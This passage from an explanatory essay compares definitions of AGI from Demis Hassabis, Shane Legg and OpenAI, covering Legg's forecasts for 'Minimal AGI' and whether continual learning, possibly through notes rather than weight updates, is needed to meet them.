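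Hassabis's definition matches Legg's full AGI, since it includes the achievements of the greatest scientists and artists. If Minimal AGI came in 2028, Legg's estimate would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, later than Hassabis's October forecast. But Legg gave those figures in December 2025 and has since become more optimistic about Minimal AGI. He still put the chance of Minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% in September 2026, but Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports a higher provisional estimate on 25 November.

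Legg doesn't think anyone has reached even the lower standard. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said we were now in the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He thought Astra did not meet OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work.

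OpenAI's definition is the easiest to meet without continual learning. It depends only on the work a system does, so a model with frozen weights and excellent notes could qualify. The model could qualify even if it failed at every job that takes months to learn, provided those jobs made up less than half of valuable cognitive work.

Legg's lower standard, minimal AGI, brings AGI closer mainly by dropping the Einstein test's requirement for genius. It still requires continual learning, because most people can start a job, get better at it over several months and retain what they have learned. A summary of Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) lists continual learning among the weaknesses of current systems, alongside reasoning and visual understanding.

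His definition doesn't specify where the learning has to be stored, though. He proposes testing a system on a wide range of things people can typically do, then letting a team spend months looking for an ordinary cognitive task it fails at. A model with frozen weights could pass if its notes and context window let it learn as well as a typical person. The team could find out by giving it an office job and checking several months later whether it had improved.
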